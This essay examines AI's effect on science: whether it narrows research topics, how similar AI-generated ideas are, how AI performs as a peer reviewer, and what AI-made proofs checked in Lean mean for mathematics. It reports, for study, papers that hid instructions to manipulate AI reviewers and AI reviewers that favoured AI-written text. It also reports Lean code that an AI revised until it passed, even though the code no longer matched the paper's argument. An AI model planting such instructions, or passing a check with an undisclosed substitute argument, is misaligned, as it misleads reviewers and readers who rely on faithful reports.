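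To address this problem, Hao and colleagues compared scientists who adopted AI with similar researchers who didn't, according to Eliza Brown's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* (2026). This controls for differences they could measure, such as field or career stage, but not for unrecorded ones, such as ambition or skill at spotting rising subjects.

The narrowing has other possible explanations. Cheap gene sequencing made some parts of biology rich in data, which would have attracted scientists whether or not they used AI. Papers that share a method also describe it in similar words, so a map based on their text might place them closer together than their subjects are. I would not dismiss the result, since the proposed mechanism is plausible and fits what happened to Genesis's first list. But a better test would be to give computing time or AI tools to a random half of the scientists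 who ask for them, then compare what the two halves study over the next five years.

### Do AI systems propose the same ideas?

Doshi and Hauser (2024) had about 300 people write very short stories and gave some of them, chosen at random, ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with, but those stories also resembled one another more than the stories written without AI ideas.

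*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas about language technology from 49 experts with ideas from an AI system. Another group of 79 experts reviewed the ideas without knowing which were which, and rated the AI's as more novel, though perhaps slightly less feasible. But when the system generated 4,000 ideas on one topic, only about 200 were distinct.

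The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because the human ideas came from 49 people, and one expert asked for 4,000 ideas would also repeat herself. But thousands of laboratories may put their questions to the same few models. If 100 groups each picked at random from 200 ideas, they would end up with about 79 different projects. Picking from 4,000, they would have about 99. The real overlap would be greater, since models rank their ideas and most users will take one near the top. Using several models may not reduce the overlap much if the 12 leading models that converged on similar hypotheses are typical.

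Laboratories could reduce the overlap by giving a model unusual starting material, such as their own unpublished data or a list of questions from patients.

### What gets automated first

AI companies were early to automate research in their own field. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the rating, so the rise is more informative than the exact level, and an outside check would make both more believable.

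There are two good explanations for why AI research came first. It is easy to automate, because its experiments are programs that return a result within hours and the company already has the data. It is also profitable, because a company that sells models gains a lot from a faster way to train them. Both explanations predict that AI research would come first, so we can't tell from this case which matters more.

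AI systems may have taken over AI research quickly because it is easy to automate or because it makes money. Research that is easy to automate but earns nobody money would show which explanation is better. One example is reanalysing old drug trials for clues about neglected diseases, which needs only files and computing. Ease is the better explanation if AI systems take over this work about as fast as they took over AI research, and money is the better explanation if it waits for years while harder, profitable work goes ahead.

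Automating AI research could still benefit everyone else, because better models also help people who study malaria. How much the models help depends on whether those researchers can afford to use them and test the resulting ideas.

### Questions no market pays for

One hope is that cheaper research will meet needs that companies ignore. Compound B, for disease 2, had an expected revenue of 0.3. If developing it cost 1 in the same units, with 0.4 going on discovery and 0.6 on trials, no company would take it on. If AI cut the cost of discovery by 90%, the total would fall to 0.64, and companies would still lose money on it. But a charity with a budget of 10 could pay for 15 such projects instead of 10, and patients with such diseases would be much better off.

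Antibiotics are a test of this argument. In 2025 a team led by James Collins at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used generative AI to design new ones. The models proposed more than 36 million compounds. The team made 24 of them, and seven killed bacteria selectively. One worked against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and another against MRSA, a drug-resistant staphylococcus, both in the laboratory and in mice. Later that year a group led by Jon Stokes at McMaster University used an AI prediction to work out how another new antibiotic kills bacteria. Stokes said this took six months and cost $60,000, while such studies can take two years and cost $2 million.

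AI has made discovery cheaper, but cost was only part of the obstacle. Doctors keep new antibiotics in reserve to stop bacteria becoming resistant to them, so even a good one may sell very little. The US company Achaogen won approval for an antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. Cheaper discovery would not have saved the company, though a buyer for its drug might have. In 2022 the National Health Service in England began paying a fixed annual fee of up to £10 million for each of two antibiotics, however few patients needed them. Phare Bio, a non-profit, is developing the compounds from Collins's team, and they will also need somebody to pay for their trials.

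Often nobody makes money by looking for new uses of existing drugs. David Fajgenbaum, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania who has Castleman disease, a rare disorder of the immune system, co-founded the non-profit Every Cure to do this. In 2025 he and his colleagues described a patient with a severe form of the disease who was about to enter hospice care. An AI ranking of existing drugs had put adalimumab, an arthritis treatment, at the top, and the patient went into remission on it. One patient can't show how often such rankings are right, but in this case a scientist who has the disease chose the question, and public money paid for much of the search.

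Genesis includes similar work. According to its drug discovery challenge, about 95% of 10,000 rare diseases have no viable treatment because their markets are small. Its chronic disease challenge would use autonomous laboratories to screen widely used chemicals, tens of thousands of which have little human safety data. Robots might be able to do the kind of testing that regulators around the Great Lakes could not, and companies would not pay for tests that could show their own products to be harmful.

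These projects are a better reason for hope than a general promise that AI will cure everything. In each, though, a government, a charity or a patient had decided the question was worth asking before AI made it easier to answer.

### Following the money

Researchers could find out which tendency is stronger by comparing the mismatch between research and disease burden in AI-run projects with that in other projects. Schmallenbach and colleagues have already measured this mismatch for published papers. Researchers would need to label projects as AI-run or not, assign each to a disease, and calculate the mismatch for both groups within the same funder and year. They would also need to count donated computing at its market price, or they would miss much of industry's contribution.

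The worry about data and revenue would look justified if AI-run projects matched the burden of disease less closely than other projects did. A closer match would mean that cheap research was reaching people the market had missed. Counting only published papers would make the match look better than it is, because AI can produce a paper about malaria for very little money. The tally should also include how many candidate treatments entered trials and how many reached patients, though those figures will take years to arrive.

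Genesis would be a good place to start, since the Secretary of Energy already has to report to the president on it every year. Under the order, the secretary must report the number of users, the state of the computing platform, publications, prototypes and commercial uses, but doesn't have to identify whose problems the research addressed.

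## What does human peer review add, and can AI replace it?

After funders have influenced which research gets done, reviewers influence which results other people read. In formal peer review, a journal or conference sends a manuscript to a few researchers in the field, who look for mistakes and assess how much the work matters. An editor or committee then decides whether to publish it. People who think findings need human critics rely on reviewers both to find mistakes and to assess importance. AI systems now do some of this work. To judge whether they could replace human reviewers, we need to know how good human reviewers are.

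### One pile of papers, two committees

The AI conference NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent its reviewers are. In 2014 its chairs picked about 10% of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

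Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe a repeat in 2021 with 882 papers, in which the reviewers didn't know which papers had a duplicate. The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23%. If they had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Again, about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. The committees agreed least about which papers should get special presentations. One chose 29 and the other chose 25, but they had only three in common.

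Cortes and Lawrence treated each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers recognise, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they corrected for leniency, personal opinion accounted for half of the variation in scores. Seven years later, they found that accepted papers with higher scores had been cited no more than other accepted papers. Among 680 rejected papers that had appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Citations are a crude measure of importance, but few people would have predicted no relationship among the accepted papers.

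Because human reviewers are inconsistent, a good paper that one committee rejects may be accepted by another. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting whichever papers had the most references, and that when errors are unavoidable, it may be better if they vary. In 2021, a paper rejected by one committee had about a 15% chance of being accepted by the other. At that rate, about 39% of rejected papers would be accepted within three more attempts. If every conference used the same AI reviewer, a good paper of a kind that the AI undervalued would probably be rejected everywhere.

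### A machine-written paper passes review

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and several universities that proposes ideas in machine learning, searches the literature, writes and runs the code, and produces a finished paper. With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) on negative results and other evidence of the limits of current methods. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they were judging came from an AI, but not which ones.

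One paper, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as planned regardless of the outcome. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

The result is real but modest. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, so it would have accepted about two of three typical submissions. The team itself judged that none of the papers was good enough for the main conference.

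People also filtered the system's output at every stage, choosing papers that suited the workshop, were formatted correctly, and came with code that ran and did what the idea described. Lu and colleagues say that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, along with others, at greater total cost. That is true, but checking whether code does what a paper claims is a large part of judging the paper, and conference reviewers seldom have time for it. If the team had submitted everything, the reviewers would have had to do the filtering.

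### What 66% accuracy means

The team also built an Automated Reviewer, which uses an OpenAI model to write five reviews of a paper and combine them into a decision. On papers from 2025, which postdate the model's training data, its balanced accuracy was 66%, the same as that of human reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often a reviewer accepts papers that the conference accepted and how often it rejects papers that the conference rejected. The Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers had the same average but made opposite errors.

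| | Second human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers that it also accepts | 48% | 83% |
| Rejected papers that it also rejects | 83% | 48% |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% |

If a conference accepted 250 of 1,000 papers, a second human committee would, at these rates, also accept about 250, though not exactly the same ones. The Automated Reviewer would accept about 600, including more than half of those the conference rejected. It may be useful for ranking papers, but its decisions would do little to filter them.

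Lu and colleagues note that the comparison isn't exact, because the two conferences receive different papers. A bigger limitation is that the figure measures agreement with past decisions, and about half of the acceptances would have changed with different reviewers. An AI could match those decisions by learning what accepted papers look like, without finding any mistakes.

### How much reviewing AI already does

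AI already writes many peer reviews, sometimes with permission and sometimes without. ICLR received 19,490 submissions and 75,800 reviews for its 2026 conference, according to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI* (2025). Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

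An independent estimate is similar. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) lists a study that put the 2025 share of AI-written reviews at about 20% for ICLR and 12% for the journal *Nature Communications*, up from almost none before 2022. Detectors can make mistakes in both directions, and in a biomedical study on the same list they mistook 83% of AI-written reviews for human ones. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) adds that many reviewers probably form their own judgement and have AI polish the wording, so their reviews don't fit a simple division into "human" and "AI".

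Some venues now have rules on how reviewers may use AI. The *Policy for AI in Reviewing* of QIP, a quantum information conference, lets reviewers use AI if they disclose it and still read and assess the paper themselves. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) let authors choose whether to require reviewers who used no AI or to allow limited use. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* makes reviewers responsible for everything in their reviews under either option.

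Enforcement of rules on AI use has been harsh at ICML and weak elsewhere. In March 2026, ICML rejected about 500 submissions without review because researchers who had submitted them broke the no-AI rule while serving as reviewers, according to *AI's latest casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that journals' rules on AI-assisted writing have neither produced reliable disclosure nor reduced the practice.

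Other conferences have tried using AI openly. The AAAI conference received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the conference kept all its human reviewers and added one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, to each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review. The AI reviews took less than a day to generate and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI paid for.

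In the survey that followed, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't. Only 14% of the reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

### Finding mistakes

AI reviewers do best at finding errors. AAAI's survey respondents rated AI reviews above human ones for catching technical errors and raising points nobody had considered, but they also found more technical errors in the AI reviews than in human ones. Biswas and colleagues then tested AAAI's system on published papers into which a language model had inserted 783 flaws. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt to the same kind of model. The test didn't include human reviewers, so it can't show whether they would catch more or fewer flaws than the AI.

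*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares AI reviewers with human ones. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI models, which could read the supplementary files and code but could not look up the published versions. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether acting on it would meaningfully improve the paper, and whether the reviewer had backed it up. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that passed all three tests.

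| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI models made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important. Of the three models' leads over the best human in the last column, only GPT-5.2's is statistically significant. I would discount that lead a little, because the AI reviewers could raise at most five points per paper and the human reviewers had no limit. A person who lists four serious problems and five typos scores lower on this measure than one who lists only the serious problems. All three models still comfortably beat the worst human reviewer, and newer models have since appeared.

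The study also gives the first good evidence on whether AI reviewers share blind spots. When each criticism from one AI reviewer was paired with each criticism from another AI reviewer of the same paper, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Part of the difference comes from the AI lists being shorter. Two lists of four points form 16 pairs, so 21% means about three matches, and most of the second list repeats the first. Two lists of nine form 81 pairs, so 3% means two or three matches, and most of the second list is new. A second human reviewer therefore adds much more than a second AI reviewer.

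Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel looks worthwhile. No human reviewer had made about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and 82% of those were correct. But if AI replaced all the reviewers, authors would lose many of the criticisms humans make. The three AI models together commented on 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had criticised, but made only 46% of the criticisms the humans had made.

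### Judging what matters

The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study rated whether a criticism mattered to the paper, but a reviewer also has to say whether the paper matters to the field. The results don't show that AI is good at judging a paper's importance to the field. Journals had already published all 82 papers, so the study couldn't test how well AI would have chosen them.

The evidence is less favourable to AI when the job is judging a paper's novelty and significance. The most common complaint in written comments on AAAI's trial was that the AI reviews judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. Of all the types of planted flaw, the system caught those in significance least often, at 45%, compared with 76% for technical correctness. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) compared human and AI reviews of 1,441 conference papers and found that people stressed novelty and clarity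 while the AI stressed experimental rigour. The AI also rated weaker papers higher than people did. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) cites work suggesting that AI reviewers may penalise innovative papers.

Human reviewers set a low standard for judging importance. They agreed on three of the papers worth highlighting in 2021, and their scores for accepted papers in 2014 did not predict citations. So the evidence shows that AI judges importance differently from human experts, but not that the experts are right. Both groups are also judging importance to researchers, and an asthma patient might rank the same papers very differently.

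Human peer review probably adds a variety of opinions from researchers who will have to work with the results, more than it adds a correct ranking. Human reviewers can also be asked to defend a bad decision. AI reviewers may share human reviewers' favouritism. *Prestige over merit* (2025) cites an audit in which AI reviewers of machine-learning papers consistently favoured highly ranked institutions.

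### Do AI reviewers prefer AI writing?

If AI reviewers favour AI-written papers, automating both writing and reviewing would make AI look better at each than it is. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by simulating a conference with 100 human-written ICLR papers and others that an AI system wrote on the same topics. An AI reviewer scored the AI-written paper higher in 66% of same-topic comparisons and the human-written one higher in 26%, a preference that human judges did not share.

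The AI-written papers contained no real experiments, because the research system predicted its results to save time. Human reviewers couldn't have known this from the text either, so the episode mostly shows that the AI reviewer was responding to how the papers read. Li and colleagues trace the bias to the AI reviewer favoring the way language models write and marking down critical discussion of topics such as risk and fairness. Because these errors were consistent, some human papers of that critical kind kept getting low scores through several rounds of revision, although human judges thought them valuable.

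Scores from the real ICLR are weak evidence on whether AI reviewers prefer AI-written papers. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports Pangram's finding that papers with more AI text received lower average scores, but people wrote or at least edited most of those reviews. Fully AI-generated reviews gave an average score of 4.4, against 4.1 for fully human ones. To find out whether that leniency is greater for AI-written papers, researchers would have to compare the scores that both kinds of reviewer gave the same papers.

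Lu and colleagues report that The AI Scientist's papers have improved steadily as the underlying models have improved, and they take this as a sign that future versions will be much better. They measured this trend with scores from their Automated Reviewer, which is itself an AI system. The papers may well have improved, but some of the rise could reflect newer models writing in a style that AI reviewers score highly.

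### When AI writes, reviews and reads

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia who helped lead the AI Scientist project, hopes to go much further, to "entire scientific communities of AI agents" that build on their own discoveries without end (UBC, *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research*, 2026). In such a community, one system would write a paper, others would review it, and others would read it and plan the next study.

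The closest thing to this so far is Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that an AI had to be the main author of every paper, though people could be co-authors. Three AI models reviewed the 253 complete submissions. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 out of 6 then went to a human expert, who didn't see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

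The AI reviewers differed greatly in severity. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2, so a paper that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each rated 3 would still pass if Gemini gave it a 6. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results. On the 79 papers that people also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the human scores by 2.7 points on average, and GPT-5's by 0.9.

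The AI reviewers caught real faults, including contradictions between a paper's abstract and its results. A separate automated check could confirm every reference in only 44% of submissions. Two papers contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the reviewers, and the organisers rejected both. Papers for which AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23% of submissions but 15% of accepted papers. Human reviewers considered some of the accepted papers correct but uncreative.

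People chose topics, co-wrote papers, read the finalists and made the final decisions at Agents4Science, so it wasn't a closed community. Its results suggest that their work was useful. But no human expert read the 174 papers that weren't finalists, so the results don't show how many good papers the AI reviewers missed.

In a fully closed community, errors that both the writer and the reviewer missed could enter the next paper as established facts. Experiments would catch some of them, but a finding about people's health might circulate for years before anyone tested it. Newer models still have a lot of room to improve as reviewers. Kim and colleagues built a benchmark that applies their scientists' criteria automatically, and the best of three newer models scored 50.5 out of a possible 100.

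### What would settle it

NeurIPS has designed an experiment for 2026 that randomly assigns reviewers, for each paper, to work without AI, to use an AI assistant freely, or to use one with structured guidance. ICML's *LLM Policy* also includes some random assignment between its two sets of rules. These trials can show whether AI help changes human reviews, but not whether AI could replace human reviewers.

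To compare how well people and AI find errors, researchers could send papers with planted mistakes to experienced human reviewers and AI systems. If people caught 60% of the mistakes and AI caught 70%, testing each group on about 350 planted mistakes would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AAAI's team has already created more than twice that many.

Whether AI can judge a paper's importance will take longer to test. A conference could repeat the two-committee experiment with AI committees alongside the human ones, keep all the rankings, and ask ten years later which papers had changed what people do. It should ask engineers, doctors and patients as well as researchers, since citations would mostly show what researchers thought. If the AI rankings predicted the answers better than the human rankings did, the only remaining reasons to keep human reviewers would be variety and accountability.

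The organisers of the next conference for AI-written papers could start by having human experts review a random sample of the papers that the AI reviewers rejected.

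## What happens to results that are checked but that nobody can explain?

In the autumn of 2026, AI companies released mathematical proofs that no person could read from start to finish, so reviewers could not judge them by reading them. The companies also released computer code that lets a program check every step. Mathematicians can therefore be almost certain that some of these results are true without yet being able to say why, and they disagree about whether such results have helped or harmed the field.

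### Four months in mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, one of which is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth under these equations. The alternative is a *blowup*, in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite within a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that a fluid starting at rest can blow up if an outside force pushes it. Clay's rules allow such a force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that OpenAI did not intend to claim the prize, and that Clay said three days later that the problem had "apparently been settled". The work took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'*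 (2026).

Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released AI-assisted results on related equations. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that the pair kept in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents had not seen any of the work before its public release, and that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence through training. As with Mestre's enzyme, outsiders have no evidence for this beyond the company's own statement.

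On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, by The Next Web's count. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results and reports that mathematicians now call the event "The Drop". Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, says that Quanta Magazine counted 377 and reported that most came from a single prompt.

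OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. The first concerns logical formulas whose variables can each be true or false. A formula with 100 variables has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible combinations, and each extra variable doubles the number. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption used in hundreds of papers, holds that no method can avoid this kind of exponential growth for the hardest formulas. OpenAI said that its model had disproved the hypothesis on 16 October and that a Lean version existed a day later, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026). The second result, about how waves smooth out over time, would also settle the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a 1917 puzzle about turning a needle around in the smallest possible area. The third is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe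 most of the fundamental forces, exists as a consistent mathematical object.

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error in a formula for estimating how many prime numbers lie below any given number is as small as possible. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

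What the companies and mathematicians released differed from one result to the next.

| Result | Announced | Released | Missing at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blowup with an outside force (OpenAI) | 8 September | Paper and Lean code | Evidence that the two contain the same proof |
| Hundreds of other problems (OpenAI) | 6 October | 722 manuscripts, many with Lean code | Lean code for the rest |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis false (OpenAI) | 26 October | Paper and Lean code | An explanation, which outside experts are to write |
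| Wave smoothing and Kakeya (OpenAI) | 26 October | Manuscript | An explanation |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | Lean code, from 10 November | The 1,147-page written proof |
| Blowup with no outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | 20 November | 79-page paper and Lean code | A data file needed to check a key step |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | 17 million lines of Lean code | A full written proof |

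The Yang–Mills proof went first to five physicists, whom OpenAI had asked to decide what to do with it. After two weeks they said they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code, but not the written proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes their statement that "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

### What a Lean check guarantees

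Lean checks proofs with a small program called the kernel. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows from axioms or earlier steps by fixed logical rules, so it rejects flawed arguments, even persuasive ones. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel can have bugs, so programmers have written several versions of it in different languages. The same bug is unlikely to turn up in all of them.

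Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. The checks on the Riemann proof answered all of them:

- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? Lean's shared library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
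- Does the code compile? Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files at the University of Waterloo.
- Does the code prove the theorem without hidden assumptions? Rubinstein found that it depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? A second kernel, written independently, checked 1,484,729 definitions and theorems and found no errors.

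The organisations that maintain Lean and its library certified the proof on 21 November. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told The New York Times that he was 98 or 99% certain it was correct. Most of OpenAI's results have weaker support. Buzzard pointed out in November that many of the October results had not yet gone through these tests.

People still have to answer the first question themselves when no trusted statement exists, and a small slip can ruin everything that follows. Suppose every part of an infinite body of fluid moves in the same direction, and its speed at time t is

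u = t / (1 − t)

One solution of the Navier–Stokes equations describes a fluid that starts at rest and reaches infinite speed at t = 1. A pressure of −x/(1 − t)², where x is the distance along the flow, accelerates the fluid without any outside force. Clay's problem excludes this example by requiring the fluid's total energy to stay finite. If someone left that requirement out of the formal statement, Lean would accept a very short proof of a blowup that was correct at every step but worthless.

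### Code that did not match the paper

OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes paper with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that Lean hadn't checked the paper itself, though readers could easily assume it had. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) begins with a much simpler case. The team gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof rewrote the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. They asked the chatbot to put this proof into Lean, and it produced a correct Lean proof using the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted it, but the written proof was still wrong.

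The team then compared parts of OpenAI's paper with the code by hand. One estimate in the paper controls the rates of change of a function by using four further rates of change of its input. The matching Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. The code also uses a different argument from the paper to bound the effect of pressure.

The team attributes such gaps to the AI's method, which is to use the paper as a guide and keep revising the code until Lean accepts it. The AI doesn't have to preserve the paper's reasoning to pass Lean's test, and if the paper contains a mistake, it has to find another argument.

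Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked one, but the other, which people can read, still needs a human referee. A mathematician might study the paper for months and come to understand an argument that doesn't work.

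Bastounis and colleagues also show that translating mathematical prose faithfully into code is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. The theorem concerns the worst cases, so people can still compare one paper with one program, though the team found this delicate and very slow.

### What a proof is for

The classic account of why a correct proof may not be enough is *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, a 1994 essay by the Fields medallist William Thurston. He argued that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is one way to do it. He thought that people were uneasy about the four-colour theorem because they wanted to understand why it was true, and that few of them doubted it.

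Thurston also described how, early in his career, he proved a series of powerful theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years many mathematicians had left the subject, and some advised students to avoid it, saying he was using up its good questions. Thurston thought good questions remained, but that he had published proofs without passing on the way of thinking that had produced them. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put much more effort into teaching his methods, and many people joined him.

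Mathematicians made similar arguments about AI in 2026. According to Heidari and Mohseni, the Leiden Declaration in June based its norms for AI in mathematics on the value of understanding. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medallists, including Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, issued their own declaration, which Tao (2026) reproduces in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They wrote that the goals of AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". In their view, solving famous problems is a means to insight, and companies that treat the problems as benchmarks could "destroy fertile ground" by mass-producing true and false statements. They also complained that companies rushed to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or credit earlier work.

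The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) rejects OpenAI's claim to have advanced mathematics and calls the release "a demonstration of power". It urges mathematicians to stop working with the company. It also points out that OpenAI's own advisory group on mathematics had said companies should not test advanced problems on internal models.

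OpenAI writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that a major goal of its work is to help scientists advance research that benefits everyone. The company says it will not seek academic credit for the October results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the outside groups that explain the physics and computer science will get credit for their write-ups, and must make sure that earlier researchers are credited too.

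OpenAI's advisers disliked this arrangement too, because choosing which experts see a result first makes access unequal and lets the company benefit from those experts' reputations. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the advisers would prefer open publication with Lean proofs, information about how the company selected its problems, and money for people to explain the answers. The selection information matters because a list of successes doesn't show how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

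### Do extra true results harm anybody?

The best defence of the companies is that a true result doesn't stop anyone from doing what they were doing before. People who want to understand primes can still work on them, and they now know that they aren't trying to prove something false. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, defended Alpöge along these lines. He compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right book in a library of every possible book, without claiming to have written it. "Now the work on RH can begin," he wrote. But Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that one doesn't fully understand.

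Calegari's argument is sound as far as knowledge goes, since proving a theorem can't make anyone know less mathematics. But it leaves out that an open problem attracts students, gives people a reason to develop new methods and shows whether those methods work. In a post on 3 September, Tao (2026), using Navier–Stokes as his example, worried that a solution written mainly by AI would "contaminate" the problem as a source of further advances. Thurston's experience with foliations shows that a burst of true theorems can drive people away even without AI, though it is one mathematician's account of one field.

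Many mathematicians left foliations, but within two weeks of the Riemann proof's appearance several were writing explanations of it. The most famous problem in mathematics will always attract attention, though, so this is weak evidence about the hundreds of less famous results in the October release. Mathematicians are more likely to leave a field where an AI has answered all the questions a doctoral student might have started with.

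### Mathematicians and everyone else

Mathematicians have a personal stake in this dispute because most of them enjoy solving problems and their careers depend on credit for solving them. Calegari agreed with another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, that the field no longer suits people who are in it for the glory. Losing the chance of glory is a real loss for someone who has spent 20 years on a problem, but it isn't a strong reason for taxpayers to pay for slower mathematics.

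Most of these results won't affect the public directly for a while. Tao wrote that a blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations would not radically change how people model the weather or the climate, because engineers already know from experience what their simulations can and can't do. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official Yang–Mills problem, called the new proof a very important milestone but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work.

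The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the main exception, because disproving it could lead to faster programs for databases and computational biology. The practical benefit may still be small, since a method can beat exponential growth in theory and be slower than existing programs on every problem that anyone needs to solve. If the method does become practical, its users will care that it works but care little about understanding the proof, just as patients cared little about the chemistry of eflornithine.

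The public has a larger stake in the long run. The Fields Medallists point out that some mathematical ideas become tools for everyone decades or centuries later. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy took comfort in number theory's lack of military use. In 1977 three computer scientists used number theory results more than two centuries old to build an encryption system that banks and websites later adopted. They could do this because generations of teachers had turned those results into something students learn. An AI that had all the theorems might have made the same connection, but somebody would still have had to judge whether to trust the encryption.

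Student numbers may be one of the first signs if what harms mathematicians differs from what harms the public. Fewer prizewinners would hurt mathematicians, but if fewer people could follow a proof, everybody would depend more on AI companies.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

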